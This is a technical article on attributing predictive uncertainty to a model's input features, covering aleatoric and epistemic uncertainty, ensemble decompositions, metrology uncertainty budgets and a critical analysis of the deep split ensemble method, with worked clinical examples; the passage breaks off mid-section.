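# Which inputs make a prediction uncertain: attributing uncertainty to features in safety-critical models

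## Predictive uncertainty and what a single figure leaves out

Models that estimate a patient's risk, a pedestrian's path or the wear on a machine part can report a single figure for the uncertainty of each prediction. Uncertainty attribution divides that figure among the model's inputs to show which measurements the uncertainty comes from. The research is recent. In *Why have a Unified Predictive Uncertainty?*, Sarawgi, Zulfikar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first such method for neural networks. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) wrote that the field had still given uncertainty little attention compared with predictions.

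Two patients await emergency abdominal surgery. A model gives each a 20% risk of death and attaches the same uncertainty to both estimates. The first patient lacks a result for albumin, a blood protein whose level falls in serious illness. A normal result would lower the risk to 5% and a low one would raise it to 35%, and the two are equally likely. The second patient has every test on file, but one in five past patients with the same results died, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from those who lived. The surgeon should get the first patient's albumin result if there is time. For the second patient there is no test to order, so it is sensible to prepare for a bad outcome, for instance by booking an intensive care bed. Because the uncertainty figure is the same for both patients, the surgeon cannot tell from it which situation a patient is in.

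Many real patients are like the first one. *Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction* (Mathiszig-Lee, Catling and colleagues, 2022) describes RUNE, a risk model built from records of 127,134 emergency laparotomies (operations that open the abdomen) in England and Wales. Albumin was missing in 59.3% of the cases and lactate, another blood test, in 36.4%. When either is missing, RUNE draws plausible values for it, computes a risk from each and displays the spread. The paper's example is a hypothetical 81-year-old man with a blocked bowel. The standard calculator puts his risk at 4.4%, just under the 5% threshold national bodies use for high risk. RUNE shows a wide spread while both test results are missing. Once they come back abnormal, the spread narrows around a higher risk.

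*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), a case study of a sepsis system, describes software that prompts clinicians to collect missing laboratory values when the uncertainty passes a threshold. This suits the first patient but not the second, who has no missing values to collect.

### Predictions, spreads and scores

A prediction is the single value that a model gives for a case, such as a hospital stay of 10 days. The model also assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. These probabilities form the predictive distribution, and predictive uncertainty is how widely that distribution spreads. Variance measures the spread as the average squared distance from the mean. If the distribution of stays is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 days, the variance is 9 and a 90% interval runs from about 5 to 15 days. Entropy measures how spread out the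 probabilities are. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.72 bits for a 20% risk of death. The entropy of a yes/no outcome depends only on the risk, so the two surgical patients had to receive the same figure.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a loss function, a rule for scoring how bad each mistake is, and defines uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the predictive distribution. When the action is a single guess and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. When the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the uncertainty is the entropy.

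Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. For a patient with a stated 20% risk of death, NLL is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the patient dies and 0.22 nats if the patient survives. If one in five such patients dies, the average NLL is 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits.

Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error. Ninety per cent intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, and one in five people with a stated risk of 20% should have the outcome. Models are often miscalibrated. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show a breast cancer model tested on new patients. Among those with an estimated recurrence risk of 0.2, the actual risk was somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.45.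 One possible cause of miscalibration is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. Mathiszig-Lee and colleagues note that 11.8% of emergency laparotomy patients in England and Wales died within 30 days in 2013–2014, compared with 9.3% in 2018–2019. A model fitted only to the early years would probably overstate the later risks.

### Noise and disagreement

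Researchers commonly divide predictive uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard survey of the distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome that the available inputs cannot explain, however much training data there is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training data. Riley and colleagues illustrated epistemic uncertainty by fitting the same type of model for death after a heart attack to 40,830 participants and then to 500 of them. The model fitted to the small sample estimated one person's risk at 0.24, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is too wide to act on. The large sample gave far more stable estimates for the same people.

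Aleatoric uncertainty is defined relative to the available inputs. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, could be predicted better than chance by someone with full knowledge of the coin's physical state, so its uncertainty is aleatoric only within a given model. In *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) turn this into the working hypothesis that new kinds of input reduce aleatoric uncertainty and new training cases reduce epistemic uncertainty. They test it partly on hospital data, where a model can start from the patient's record and add laboratory tests and then microbiological cultures.

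A new input reduces uncertainty on average, but some values of it can increase uncertainty. For the first surgical patient, an albumin result would lower the entropy from 0.72 bits to 0.61 on average, but a low result would put the risk at 35% and raise the entropy to 0.93.

The usual tool for estimating the two kinds is an ensemble, several models trained for the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks predict a patient's hospital stay as 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 days, and each also predicts a noise variance of 4 around its own figure. With M members, means μᵢ, variances σᵢ² and an overall mean μ̄, the split is:

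total variance = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average predicted noise, here 4. The second is the disagreement between members. The five means lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 days from their average of 10, and the squares of those distances average 2. The total is 6. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation*, a 2025 paper on forecasting pedestrians' paths, uses this formula and treats the noise term as aleatoric and the disagreement term as epistemic. Five other networks that all predict 10 days with a noise variance of 6 would also give a total of 6, with no disagreement.

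Entropy can be split in the same way. Watson and colleagues measure total uncertainty as the entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. If two models predict a patient's risk of death as 10% and 30%, the averaged risk is 20% and the total entropy is 0.722 bits. The models' own entropies average 0.675 bits, so the epistemic part, which comes from their disagreement, is 0.047 bits.

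These labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that with finite data the two entropy terms only estimate the irreducible and reducible uncertainty, and can be far off. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) goes further with a construction that can be restated using hospital wards. All the training cases come from ward A, where outcomes are coin flips. In ward B, outcomes are either all good or all bad, with even odds, and the cases from ward A give no evidence of which. A prediction for ward B then carries one bit of uncertainty, all of which the standard measure counts as epistemic. No number of further cases from ward A would reduce it, but a single case from ward B would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore best understood as the part that more data of the right kind would reduce.

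Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can misstate epistemic uncertainty in both directions. Under some training regimes it shrinks to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, and under others it reflects the networks' random starting weights, at a scale that depends on a training setting. These errors carry over to any method that attributes the disagreement to particular inputs.

### Kind and input are separate questions

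Both surgical patients' uncertainty is aleatoric. More training cases wouldn't reduce it, because the model already gives the right risk for people with the same known results. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, even if an ensemble estimated them perfectly, would therefore not help the surgeon distinguish the two patients any more than the single figure did. The patients differ because one is missing an albumin value, which is an input to the model.

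Feature attribution, the established way of tying a model's output to its inputs, gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. If a patient's predicted risk is 20% and the average is 11%, an attribution might assign 6 of the 9 percentage points of difference to age and 3 to kidney function. Uncertainty attribution also gives each input a number, but for how much it contributed to the prediction's uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) defines it as a vector of these contributions.

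An ordinary attribution of a prediction doesn't show which inputs make it uncertain. Watson and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X and Z, each a random number between 0 and 1, and an outcome drawn from a bell curve with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so an ordinary attribution assigns it entirely to X. Yet the outcome usually falls close to the prediction when Z is 0.1, while the prediction is nearly useless when Z is 0.9.

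Knowing which input makes a prediction uncertain does not establish whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Suppose an attribution identifies age as the main source of uncertainty for a patient of 96. The uncertainty may be epistemic because the training data held very few people of that age, in which case the developers should collect more. Or it may be aleatoric because recovery at 96 varies a great deal, in which case more data would not reduce the uncertainty. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses only the kind of uncertainty to decide what explanation to give. It withholds an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows the nearest training case with a different outcome, and otherwise it shows which inputs mattered to the prediction. This is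 useful, but it does not identify the inputs that make the prediction uncertain.

Inputs are often related, and a separate uncertainty figure for each of fifty voice measurements would not be useful. A feature cluster is a group of inputs that a method treats as one source, such as all the acoustic measurements of a voice. The cluster contains columns of the data, not patients. Sarawgi and colleagues form clusters by statistical correlation, expert judgement or data type, and their deep split ensemble produces one uncertainty figure for each cluster.

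### The argument for reporting the source

The case for putting such figures in front of users rests on three premises:

1. A total uncertainty figure hides its source.
2. Methods can estimate the source well enough.
3. Auditors and users act better when they know it.

If all three hold, deployed systems should report the source of their uncertainty along with its size.

Many combinations of parts add up to the same sum, so a total generally can't show which sources of uncertainty produced it. Sarawgi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a unified figure is "fundamentally" unable to distinguish the sources. A better choice of total helps only a little. RUNE reports the spread of the risk itself, which would distinguish the two surgical patients. But Mathiszig-Lee and colleagues explain that this spread combines imprecision in the model's coefficients with the effect of missing tests.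 The patient without an albumin result could have the same spread as one whose tests are complete but whose combination of conditions was rare in the training data.

RUNE's results suggest that a missing test, which the surgeon can see in the record without any attribution, is a poor guide to how uncertain a prediction is. Where only albumin was missing, the width of the risk distribution had a median of 3.8 percentage points but ranged from 0.3 to 18.3 for the middle 95% of those patients. Where neither albumin nor lactate was missing, the median width was 1.6 points, but widths still reached 12.9.

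It is much less clear whether anyone can estimate the source well enough. An estimate needs a sound measure of total uncertainty, and Young's results cast doubt on the most common measure of the epistemic part. It also needs an agreed meaning for "contributed", which has several possible meanings because methods can divide different quantities among the features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that, for one family of methods, the choice of quantity determines which aspect of the uncertainty a method explains.

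The claim about better action needs evidence from people. Sarawgi and colleagues write that they "believe" anyone who makes decisions with such a system will benefit, such as a doctor who can see the uncertainty tied to each type of input. Their experiments measure prediction error, NLL and calibration, but don't involve doctors making decisions. Riley and colleagues want clinical models to indicate their uncertainty, but advise against showing it to every patient by default because it can be hard to understand and may cause anxiety. A breakdown by input gives the reader more to interpret than a single interval.

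Attributing uncertainty to the wrong feature can be worse than reporting only the total uncertainty. Suppose a prediction is uncertain because the training data included few similar patients, but the surgeon is told that albumin is the source. The surgeon may delay an urgent operation for a blood test that does not reduce the uncertainty. Given only the total, the surgeon would have had no reason to wait for that test.

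## Four meanings of "this input drives the uncertainty"

Someone who says that an input drives a prediction's uncertainty may mean any of four things:

- **Propagated error:** the input's measurement is imprecise, and its error passes into the prediction.
- **Noise level:** the input's value marks a case whose outcome is hard to predict.
- **Information:** the prediction would be more uncertain without the input.
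- **Unfamiliarity:** the value was rare in the training data, so the members of an ensemble disagree about it.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's hospital stay in days from four inputs. A and B are blood measurements, C records a chronic condition and D is the dose of a drug. The prediction is 3A + B. The developers fitted the model to precise laboratory measurements, but the hospital uses quicker tests. After these tests, the true values of A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 2 around their readings. Without the tests, the standard deviations would be 2 and 6, the normal variation between patients. The errors in A and B are independent, and C and D are exact.

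The noise variance is typically 1, but for patients with this chronic condition it is 16. The model is an ensemble of three members, which agree about common doses of the drug. This patient's dose was very rare in training, and the members' predictions differ from their average by −3, 0 and 3 days. The squares of those differences average 6. The errors in A and B contribute 9 and 4, as the next formula shows, so:

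total variance = 9 + 4 + 16 + 6 = 35

### Propagated error

The slope of a model with respect to an input is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one unit. An error in the input changes the prediction by roughly the slope times the error. Variance is in squared units, so the contribution of input xᵢ is:

(∂f/∂xᵢ)² × u²(xᵢ)

Here f is the model, ∂f/∂xᵢ is its slope with respect to input xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the standard deviation of that input's error. A contributes 3² × 1² = 9 to the prediction's variance and B contributes 1² × 2² = 4. B has the less precise test, but A contributes more because the model triples any error in A.

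The formula comes from metrology, the science of measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), adds up the contributions of independent inputs to get the variance of a measurement result. Laboratories list these contributions in an uncertainty budget, which JCGM defines as a statement of an uncertainty, its components and how they combine.

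The 2008 guide includes an uncertainty budget for a 50 mm length gauge that a laboratory compares with a standard gauge. The standard's own calibration contributes a standard deviation of 25 nanometres, a possible temperature difference between the gauges 16.6, the comparison 9.7 and a difference in thermal expansion 2.9. The total is 32 nanometres rather than 54 because the variances add, not the standard deviations. A perfect comparison would lower the total only to 30. The standard's calibration accounts for 62% of the variance, so the laboratory would gain more from a more accurately calibrated standard.

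Medical testing also includes such analysis. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) lists ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, among those that require laboratories to identify the major sources of uncertainty in their measurements.

A slope describes small changes in one input at a time, so the formula can miss inputs that matter in combination. In an example from a supplement to the guide, a laboratory calibrates a 100 g weight against a reference weight and corrects for air buoyancy. The correction multiplies two differences, one between the air's density and a reference value, and the other between the reciprocals of the two weights' densities. The best estimate of each difference is zero, so changing one density alone doesn't affect the result. The formula therefore attributes no uncertainty to the three densities and gives a total of 0.054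 mg. A simulation that varies all the inputs together gives 0.075 mg, with the three densities accounting for nearly half of the variance.

Inputs can also share errors. Suppose poor storage of a blood sample affected both readings, so that the errors in A and B had a correlation of 0.5. The total variance would rise by 2 × 3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 6. This extra 6 comes from A and B together, so any split between them is a convention. Ignoring the correlation can also make the total badly wrong. In the 2008 guide, JCGM considers ten resistors calibrated against the same standard and connected in series. Their combined uncertainty is 1 ohm, but treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm.

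Whether propagated error belongs in the total depends on the training data. If the developers had fitted the model to the hospital's quick tests, errors in those tests would have made the outcomes look noisier during training. The learned noise variance would already include their effect, so adding 9 and 4 would count it twice. JCGM's guide similarly warns against double-counting effects that already contribute to the observed variation in a measurement.

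The formula also needs a figure for each input's error. Thiagarajan, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Through Input Uncertainties*, assumed the same small variance for every input and passed it through a neural network layer by layer. Where a layer computes a weighted sum, the variance of the result is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight, as in the formula above. After training, they raised the variance of a prediction by factors of 1.1 to 2.5 without changing the prediction or the network. They then calculated how much each input's variance would have to grow to produce that increase, and gave the highest scores to the inputs whose variances grew most.

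They tried this on a network that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The highest score went to a measure of amplitude variation for a patient with milder symptoms, and to one of frequency variation for a patient with more severe symptoms. Thiagarajan and colleagues describe such results as the model's hypothesis, not a description of the real world. Every input started with the same assumed variance, so the scores cannot show that a measurement is imprecise. They can still help identify a badly chosen input. In a second dataset, on household energy use, the scores attributed large prediction variances to two columns of random numbers, and retraining without those columns made the variances much smaller.

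### Noise level

The hospital records C exactly, so C contributes no measurement error. C matters because patients with the condition have less predictable stays. Their noise variance is 16, compared with 1 for patients without it, so C accounts for an excess of 15. That excess depends on the comparison group. In a specialist clinic where every patient had the condition, a variance of 16 would be typical and the excess would be zero.

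The X–Z example from Watson and colleagues, in which the outcome has mean X and variance Z², isolates this meaning. Z alone determines the outcome's spread, but its propagated error is zero because the predicted mean does not change with Z.

To find inputs like Z, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, gave a neural network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises the following sum over all cases, where y is the actual outcome:

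Σ [log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²]

The second term penalizes a small variance where errors are large, and the first penalizes a large variance everywhere. The best variance for a given set of inputs is the average squared error across similar cases. Iversen and colleagues then apply an ordinary feature attribution method to the variance output instead of the mean. In the X–Z example, a well-trained network would output a variance of Z², so the attribution would go entirely to Z.

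This kind of attribution describes an association. C might cause irregular recoveries, or patients with C might go to a ward with irregular discharge practices. A more precise test or more training cases with the same inputs would not reduce the noise in either case. Unless the staff find a new input that distinguishes between patients with C, they can only be cautious, for instance by keeping a bed available for longer. Iversen and colleagues point out that a user faced with high uncertainty can either stop relying on the model or accept the risk. Knowing which factor is behind the uncertainty lets an expert judge whether that factor is relevant to the case.

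### Information

Comparing the uncertainty with and without an input measures how much information the input provides. Without its reading, B would contribute 6² = 36 to the variance instead of 4, an increase of 32. Without its reading, A would contribute 3² × 2² = 36 instead of 9, an increase of 27. B now ranks above A, although A has the larger propagated error, because B's test reduces B's standard deviation to a third, while A's test only halves A's.

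"Without the input" can mean two calculations, and Watson and colleagues define a version of each using entropy. The first calculates the uncertainty for each plausible value of the input and averages the results. In the hospital example, the variance is 35 whatever A's reading is, so this calculation gives A no contribution. The second leaves out the reading before calculating the uncertainty, which gives a variance of 62. The difference of 27 is the variance of the predictions across all the readings A might have had.

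The averaging calculation measures the noise level. In the version by Watson and colleagues, the contributions add up to the entropy for this case minus the average entropy over all cases. Only the calculation that leaves the reading out measures information, so software that uses the averaging calculation would miss the value of both blood tests.

Information can also be negative. If C were missing and the model assumed the typical noise variance of 1, the total would fall from 35 to 20. C's contribution is therefore −15 as information but +15 as noise level, so C would be at the bottom of a chart of information and at the top of a chart of noise level. Deleting C from the record would reduce the reported variance, but the patient's stay would be just as hard to predict.

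The choice between variance and entropy matters here too. In the X–Z example, the variance given X alone is 1/3, the average value of Z². Learning Z changes the variance to Z², which also averages 1/3, so it doesn't reduce the variance on average. It does reduce the entropy on average, because it changes the shape of the predictive distribution, and entropy falls on average whenever the outcome depends on the variable learned.

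Contributions measured by entropy also need not add up to the inputs' combined effect. If the hospital model's predictive distribution is roughly a bell curve, losing B's reading adds 0.47 bits and losing A's adds 0.41, but losing both adds only 0.71, less than the sum of 0.88. The contribution assigned to each input therefore depends on which reading is removed first. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, average each input's contribution over the possible orders.

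A large information figure is a reason to obtain a missing input. The hospital already has B's reading for this patient, so the 32 is a reduction the test has already achieved. The figure is a reason to order the test for the next patient, although the choice of tests also depends on their cost.

### Unfamiliarity

Each of the three ensemble members predicts 3A + B plus its own adjustment for the dose D. The adjustments are zero for common doses, which had many training cases. For this patient's dose they are −3, 0 and 3, because too few training patients took it to determine its effect. These adjustments average to zero, so the disagreement does not show in the ensemble's prediction.

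Iversen and colleagues describe a method that explains each ensemble member's prediction separately and then calculates how the explanations vary together across members. In this example, the attributions to D would be −3, 0 and 3, with a variance of 6. The attributions to A and B would be identical in all three members, so their variance would be zero. C would also get zero, because all three members predict a noise variance of 16. Iversen and colleagues note that the method cannot explain aleatoric uncertainty.

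Sometimes each value is common but the combination is rare. Many training patients may have had the chronic condition and many may have taken high doses, but few with the condition may have taken high doses. The disagreement would then come from the combination, and collecting more data from high-dose patients without the condition might not resolve it.

A low score does not prove that a value is familiar either. Young's results show that ensemble disagreement can disappear while epistemic uncertainty remains. If all three members had made the same prediction for the rare dose, D's contribution would have been zero, even though the training data contained just as few patients at that dose.

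When the disagreement does reflect a lack of data, the remedy is more training cases with similar doses. Measuring the dose again would not help, because the dose is already known exactly.

### Matching the remedy to the meaning

The table lists each input's contribution to the variance under each meaning. D's information figure is −6 because a model that assumed a common dose would show no disagreement.

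| Meaning | A | B | C | D | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated error | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | A better instrument |
| Noise level, above typical | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | Caution |
| Information | 27 | 32 | −15 | −6 | Obtaining the input if it is missing |
| Unfamiliarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | More training data |

Confusing the meanings can waste money. Suppose a hospital is told only that B is the main source of uncertainty, based on B's information figure of 32, and buys a better test for B. Even a perfect test for B would lower the variance only from 35 to 31, while a perfect test for A would lower it to 26.

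The rows for propagated error, excess noise and disagreement can go into one budget. They add up to 34, and the typical noise of 1 brings the total to 35. The information figures do not belong there, because they compare the current prediction with ones the model would make from fewer inputs.

An uncertainty report must therefore state which meaning each figure has. For noise level, it must also state the baseline, because C's 15 is the amount above the typical patient's level. "B: 4, from measurement error" and "B: 32, the increase if this test were missing" are both correct for the same patient, but "B: 32" without that explanation could lead the hospital to buy the wrong test.

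## Uncertainty per cluster of inputs: the deep split ensemble

Sarawgi and colleagues designed the deep split ensemble to give each feature cluster its own uncertainty figure. They present these figures as separating the sources of noise in the data, but they don't derive what a figure measures. Given how the model learns, a cluster's figure is a noise level, namely the whole model's typical squared error in cases with the same values in that cluster. It can reflect some kinds of noise and be completely unaffected by others.

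### How the method works

The developers first assign each input to exactly one cluster, by default grouping inputs by correlation. The procedure starts with every input on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the distance between their least correlated members. Merging stops at a distance threshold, which Sarawgi and colleagues set at 50% or 75% of the largest distance. On a dataset of Boston house prices, this gave three clusters. One held eight inputs, including the crime rate, air pollution and property tax. Another held four, including the number of rooms and the distance to workplaces. The third held only whether the area borders the Charles River.

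Experts can also choose the clusters. For data from a power plant, they separated a vacuum reading at the steam turbine from three weather readings that affect the gas turbine. When the data include several modalities (types of data, such as sound and text), each modality can be a cluster, as in a study of Alzheimer's speech recordings.

Each cluster gets its own sub-network, whose share of the hidden units (the network's internal computing units) is proportional to the cluster's number of inputs. With 50 hidden units, the Boston clusters would get about 31, 15 and 4. Each sub-network receives only its own cluster and outputs a variance. The sub-networks also jointly produce a single prediction, because Sarawgi and colleagues wanted it to draw on all the inputs.

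Training minimises the NLL of a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution with k dimensions, one for each cluster. The actual outcome y appears k times, once in each dimension, and every dimension has the same mean μ. The covariance matrix is diagonal, which treats the errors in different dimensions as independent. Apart from a constant, the loss for one case is:

½ Σᵢ [log σᵢ²(cᵢ) + (y − μ(x))²/σᵢ²(cᵢ)]

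Here cᵢ is the set of values in cluster i, σᵢ²(cᵢ) is the variance from its sub-network, and μ(x) is the prediction from all the inputs. Suppose the model predicts a test score of 10, the actual score is 13, and two clusters have variances of 4 and 9. The squared error is 9 for both clusters, so the first adds ½(ln 4 + 9/4) = 1.82 to the loss and the second adds ½(ln 9 + 9/9) = 1.60.

A patient has only one score, but this distribution describes k scores, and a random draw from it would give a different score for each cluster. The model therefore outputs k spreads around one prediction, but no total spread.

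Finally, Sarawgi and colleagues trained an ensemble of five of these networks and averaged their predictions. They also tried single networks and ensembles of ten, which did slightly worse on most datasets.

### Benchmark results

Sarawgi and colleagues tested the deep split ensemble on nine standard regression datasets. On the Boston data, its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 2.53, compared with 3.28 for a deep ensemble, in which each network outputs one mean and one variance from all the inputs. In the paper's main comparison with three other methods, the deep split ensemble had the lowest RMSE, or tied for the lowest, on six of the nine datasets.

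The deep split ensemble did much worse than the deep ensemble on Kin8nm, a dataset about the movement of a robot arm, with an RMSE of 0.19 against 0.09. Kin8nm has eight inputs, all joint angles, and the correlation procedure put each angle in its own cluster. This probably hurt accuracy because the position of an arm depends on how its joint angles combine. If the eight sub-networks meet only at the output, the prediction is a sum of eight separate effects and can't represent those combinations.

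The deep split ensemble's published NLL, averaged over its clusters, is 2.23 on the Boston data, compared with 2.41 for the deep ensemble. In principle, splitting the variance can't improve the NLL, because the full set of inputs contains all the information in any one cluster. The improvement must come from better predictions, or from variances that are easier to learn with fewer inputs.

Sarawgi and colleagues also compared their method with the averaged predictions of separate ensembles, one for each cluster. On the Boston data, this baseline had an RMSE of 5.11, about twice that of the deep split ensemble. The baseline is weak because none of its networks receives all the inputs. It also used training settings from earlier papers, while the deep split ensemble used settings specific to each dataset, with 1,000 to 4,000 passes through the training data.

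The choice of clusters made little difference to accuracy. With the experts' clusters, the RMSE was 4.07 on the power plant data and 0.59 on a wine dataset, compared with 4.04 and 0.60 for clusters based on correlation. All of these results are Sarawgi and colleagues' own, and their laboratory lists the paper as a preprint.

### What a cluster's figure measures

The following derivation is not in the paper, but it needs only the paper's loss function. Hold the prediction fixed and consider all the cases with the same values in cluster i. The sub-network receives nothing else, so it must give them all the same variance v. If their average squared error is m, their average loss from this cluster is ½(log v + m/v). The slope of this expression is zero when v = m, so the best variance is:

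σᵢ²(cᵢ) = E[(y − μ(x))² | cᵢ]

The right-hand side is the average squared error among cases with those values in cluster i. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes the same mechanism in networks with one variance output. In a deep split network, the error is that of the whole model, which uses every input to make its prediction. The average therefore doesn't measure the error the model would make from cluster i alone, or how much the error would increase if cluster i were missing.

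Averaged over all cases, each cluster's variance equals the model's entire mean squared error, so the clusters' variances can't be shares of that error.

Suppose a model predicts hospital stays as well as its inputs allow. The noise variance is 1, plus 8 for patients with a chronic condition and plus 4 for those who live alone. Half of the patients have the condition and half live alone, independently of each other, so the mean squared error is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. For a patient with the condition who lives alone, the noise variance is 13. The cluster containing the condition has a variance of 1 + 8 + 2 = 11, since half of the patients with the condition live alone. The cluster containing the living situation has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The two cluster variances add up to 20, which is more than the patient's noise variance of 13.

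Subtracting the mean squared error from each figure fixes the problem in this example. The condition then adds 4 to the average of 7 and living alone adds 2, for a total of 13. Sarawgi and colleagues don't subtract it, but a deployed system easily could. The subtraction works whenever the clusters are independent and each adds its own amount of noise.

If every patient with the condition also lived alone, both clusters would have a variance of 13 for these patients, which is 6 above the average of 7. Adding both differences to the average would give 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 instead of 13. Grouping inputs by correlation helps avoid this double counting, because it tends to put such a pair in the same cluster.

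A high figure also doesn't mean that the cluster's own measurements are noisy. One of the paper's demonstrations uses the outcome y = (x₁³ + ε₁)(x₂³ + ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random errors with a variance of 9. Sarawgi and colleagues write that the separate figures capture the noise in each input. But multiplying out the brackets shows that x₂³ multiplies ε₁, the error attached to the other input. The noise variance is:

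9x₁⁶ + 9x₂⁶ + 81

When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, this comes to 9 + 576 + 81 = 666. The 576 comes from ε₁ but grows with x₂, so the figure for x₂ rises. An engineer who took this rise as a sign of a faulty x₂ sensor would replace the wrong part.

The squared error also includes mistakes that a better model would have avoided. On Kin8nm, the mean squared error was about 0.036 for the deep split ensemble and about 0.008 for the deep ensemble. More than three-quarters of the variance in the Kin8nm figures therefore came from the split model's avoidable errors.

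### Nearly equal scores

Sarawgi and colleagues published a separate NLL for each cluster, and most are nearly equal. The table compares them with the NLL of a model that has the same RMSE but gives every case the same variance. This constant-variance NLL, ½ ln(2π × RMSE²) + ½, is not from the paper and is approximate because the published errors are rounded averages over several test sets. The table leaves out the ninth dataset, whose RMSE rounds to zero.

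| Dataset | RMSE | NLL with a constant variance | Published NLL of each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.53 | 2.35 | 2.23, 2.20, 2.26 |
| Concrete | 4.40 | 2.90 | 2.84, 2.85, 2.87 |
| Energy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.26, 0.30 |
| Kin8nm | 0.19 | −0.24 | −0.19 to −0.21 |
| Power | 4.04 | 2.82 | 2.79, 2.80 |
| Protein | 4.05 | 2.82 | 2.68, 2.80, 2.81 |
| Wine | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 |
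| Yacht | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.45, 0.36 |

Since all the variances have the same average, a cluster gets a lower NLL when its values help predict where the errors are large. Equal scores therefore don't mean that the clusters contribute equally to the uncertainty. On the yacht data, the cluster with the much lower NLL contains the Froude number, a measure of a boat's speed relative to its length, and the model's errors probably vary a great deal with speed. This cluster's lower NLL indicates a more important source of uncertainty, not a less important one.

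On the wine and Kin8nm data, the clusters did no better than a constant variance. On the Boston data, the river cluster has one yes/no input, so its sub-network can output only two variances. Its NLL of 2.26 is still almost as good as the 2.23 of the cluster with eight inputs.

However, NLL is not very sensitive to this kind of information. Suppose the noise variance was 3.25 in half of the cases and 6.75 in the other half. A model that identified the two groups perfectly would improve the NLL by only 0.03 over one that always predicted a variance of 5. So the Boston and concrete figures might vary usefully from case to case, but the published scores are little evidence that they do.

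### Noise that depends on two clusters together

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two test results, each scaled so that positive means above normal and negative means below. The noise variance is 9 when they have the same sign and 1 when they have opposite signs. For each result, both signs are equally common, and the two results are independent. They are in separate clusters, and the model's prediction is as good as possible.

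When x₁ is positive, x₂ is positive half of the time, so the average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The average is also 5 when x₁ is negative, and the same holds for x₂. Both clusters therefore have a variance of 5 for every patient, although the true noise variance is either 9 or 1. Subtracting the mean squared error leaves zero for both clusters. More training data would not help, because 5 is the correct solution to the problem each sub-network is trained on.

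Putting both inputs in one cluster would allow a variance of 9 or 1, but the correlation procedure would tend to separate them because their signs are independent. Correlation measures whether two inputs tend to move together, which doesn't determine whether they affect the noise together. When the signs match, Shapley values for clusters could instead split the extra 4 equally between the two inputs.

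The calibration test in the paper would only partly expose this failure. For each cluster, Sarawgi and colleagues used that cluster's variance to build intervals from 10% to 90% around the shared prediction, then counted how many actual outcomes fell inside each. On the Boston and concrete data, they found good calibration, and the calibration curves were more similar across clusters than with the separate ensembles.

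In the same-sign example with bell-curve noise, a 90% interval based on a variance of 5 would contain 89% of the outcomes, which looks almost perfect, but it would contain only 78% of them when the signs match and nearly all of them when they don't. The 50% intervals would contain 63%, so the full calibration curve would show a problem, but it would be identical for both clusters. Sarawgi and colleagues treat similar curves across clusters as a strength, but a model would also produce them if every cluster had roughly the same variance for every case.

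### Disagreement and the noise-injection test

The ensemble adds its disagreement to the variances. The paper's formula for the final variance of cluster i can be rearranged as:

(1/5) Σₑ σₑ²(cᵢ) + (1/5) Σₑ (μₑ − μ̄)²

This is the usual split of an ensemble's uncertainty into average noise and disagreement, where e indexes the five networks. The disagreement term doesn't depend on i because the clusters share one prediction.

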